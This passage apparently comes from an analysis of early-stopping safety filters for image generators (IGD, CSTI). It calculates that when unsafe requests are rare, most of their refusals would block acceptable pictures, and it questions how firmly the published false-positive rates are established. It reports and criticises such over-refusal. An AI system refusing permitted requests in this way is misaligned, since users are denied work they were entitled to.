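At the average rate, about 95% of the generations that IGD stopped would have produced acceptable pictures, so most of the computing time saved would come from blocking acceptable pictures that users had asked for.

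CSTI does better, but most of its refusals would also be wrong when unsafe requests are rare. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it caught 94.76% of unsafe prompts with a 5% false-positive rate, so if 1% of requests were unsafe, about 16% of its refusals would be correct. If 15% were unsafe, both filters' refusals would be much more reliable, and even IGD's would be correct about half the time.

An operator could treat the early verdict as a warning instead of a refusal, finishing the flagged pictures and passing them to an image filter. Suppose that filter catches 95% of unsafe pictures, refuses 5% of safe ones, and makes its mistakes independently of IGD. Of IGD's 1,756 flagged requests, the system would then refuse about 90 unsafe ones and 83 safe ones, so slightly more than half of its refusals would be correct. It would also let through about 10 unsafe pictures instead of 5, and it would lose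 the time saved by stopping early. But the image filter would need to examine fewer than a fifth of all pictures.

The published false-positive rates are uncertain. Li and colleagues set the 5% rate on 300 harmless prompts, which allows 15 false alarms. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, or roughly 300 to 800 of the 9,900 safe requests in the example. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter's rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms, or more than 1,000 with a few. Those prompts would also have to resemble what the service's users type, which MSCOCO captions do not.
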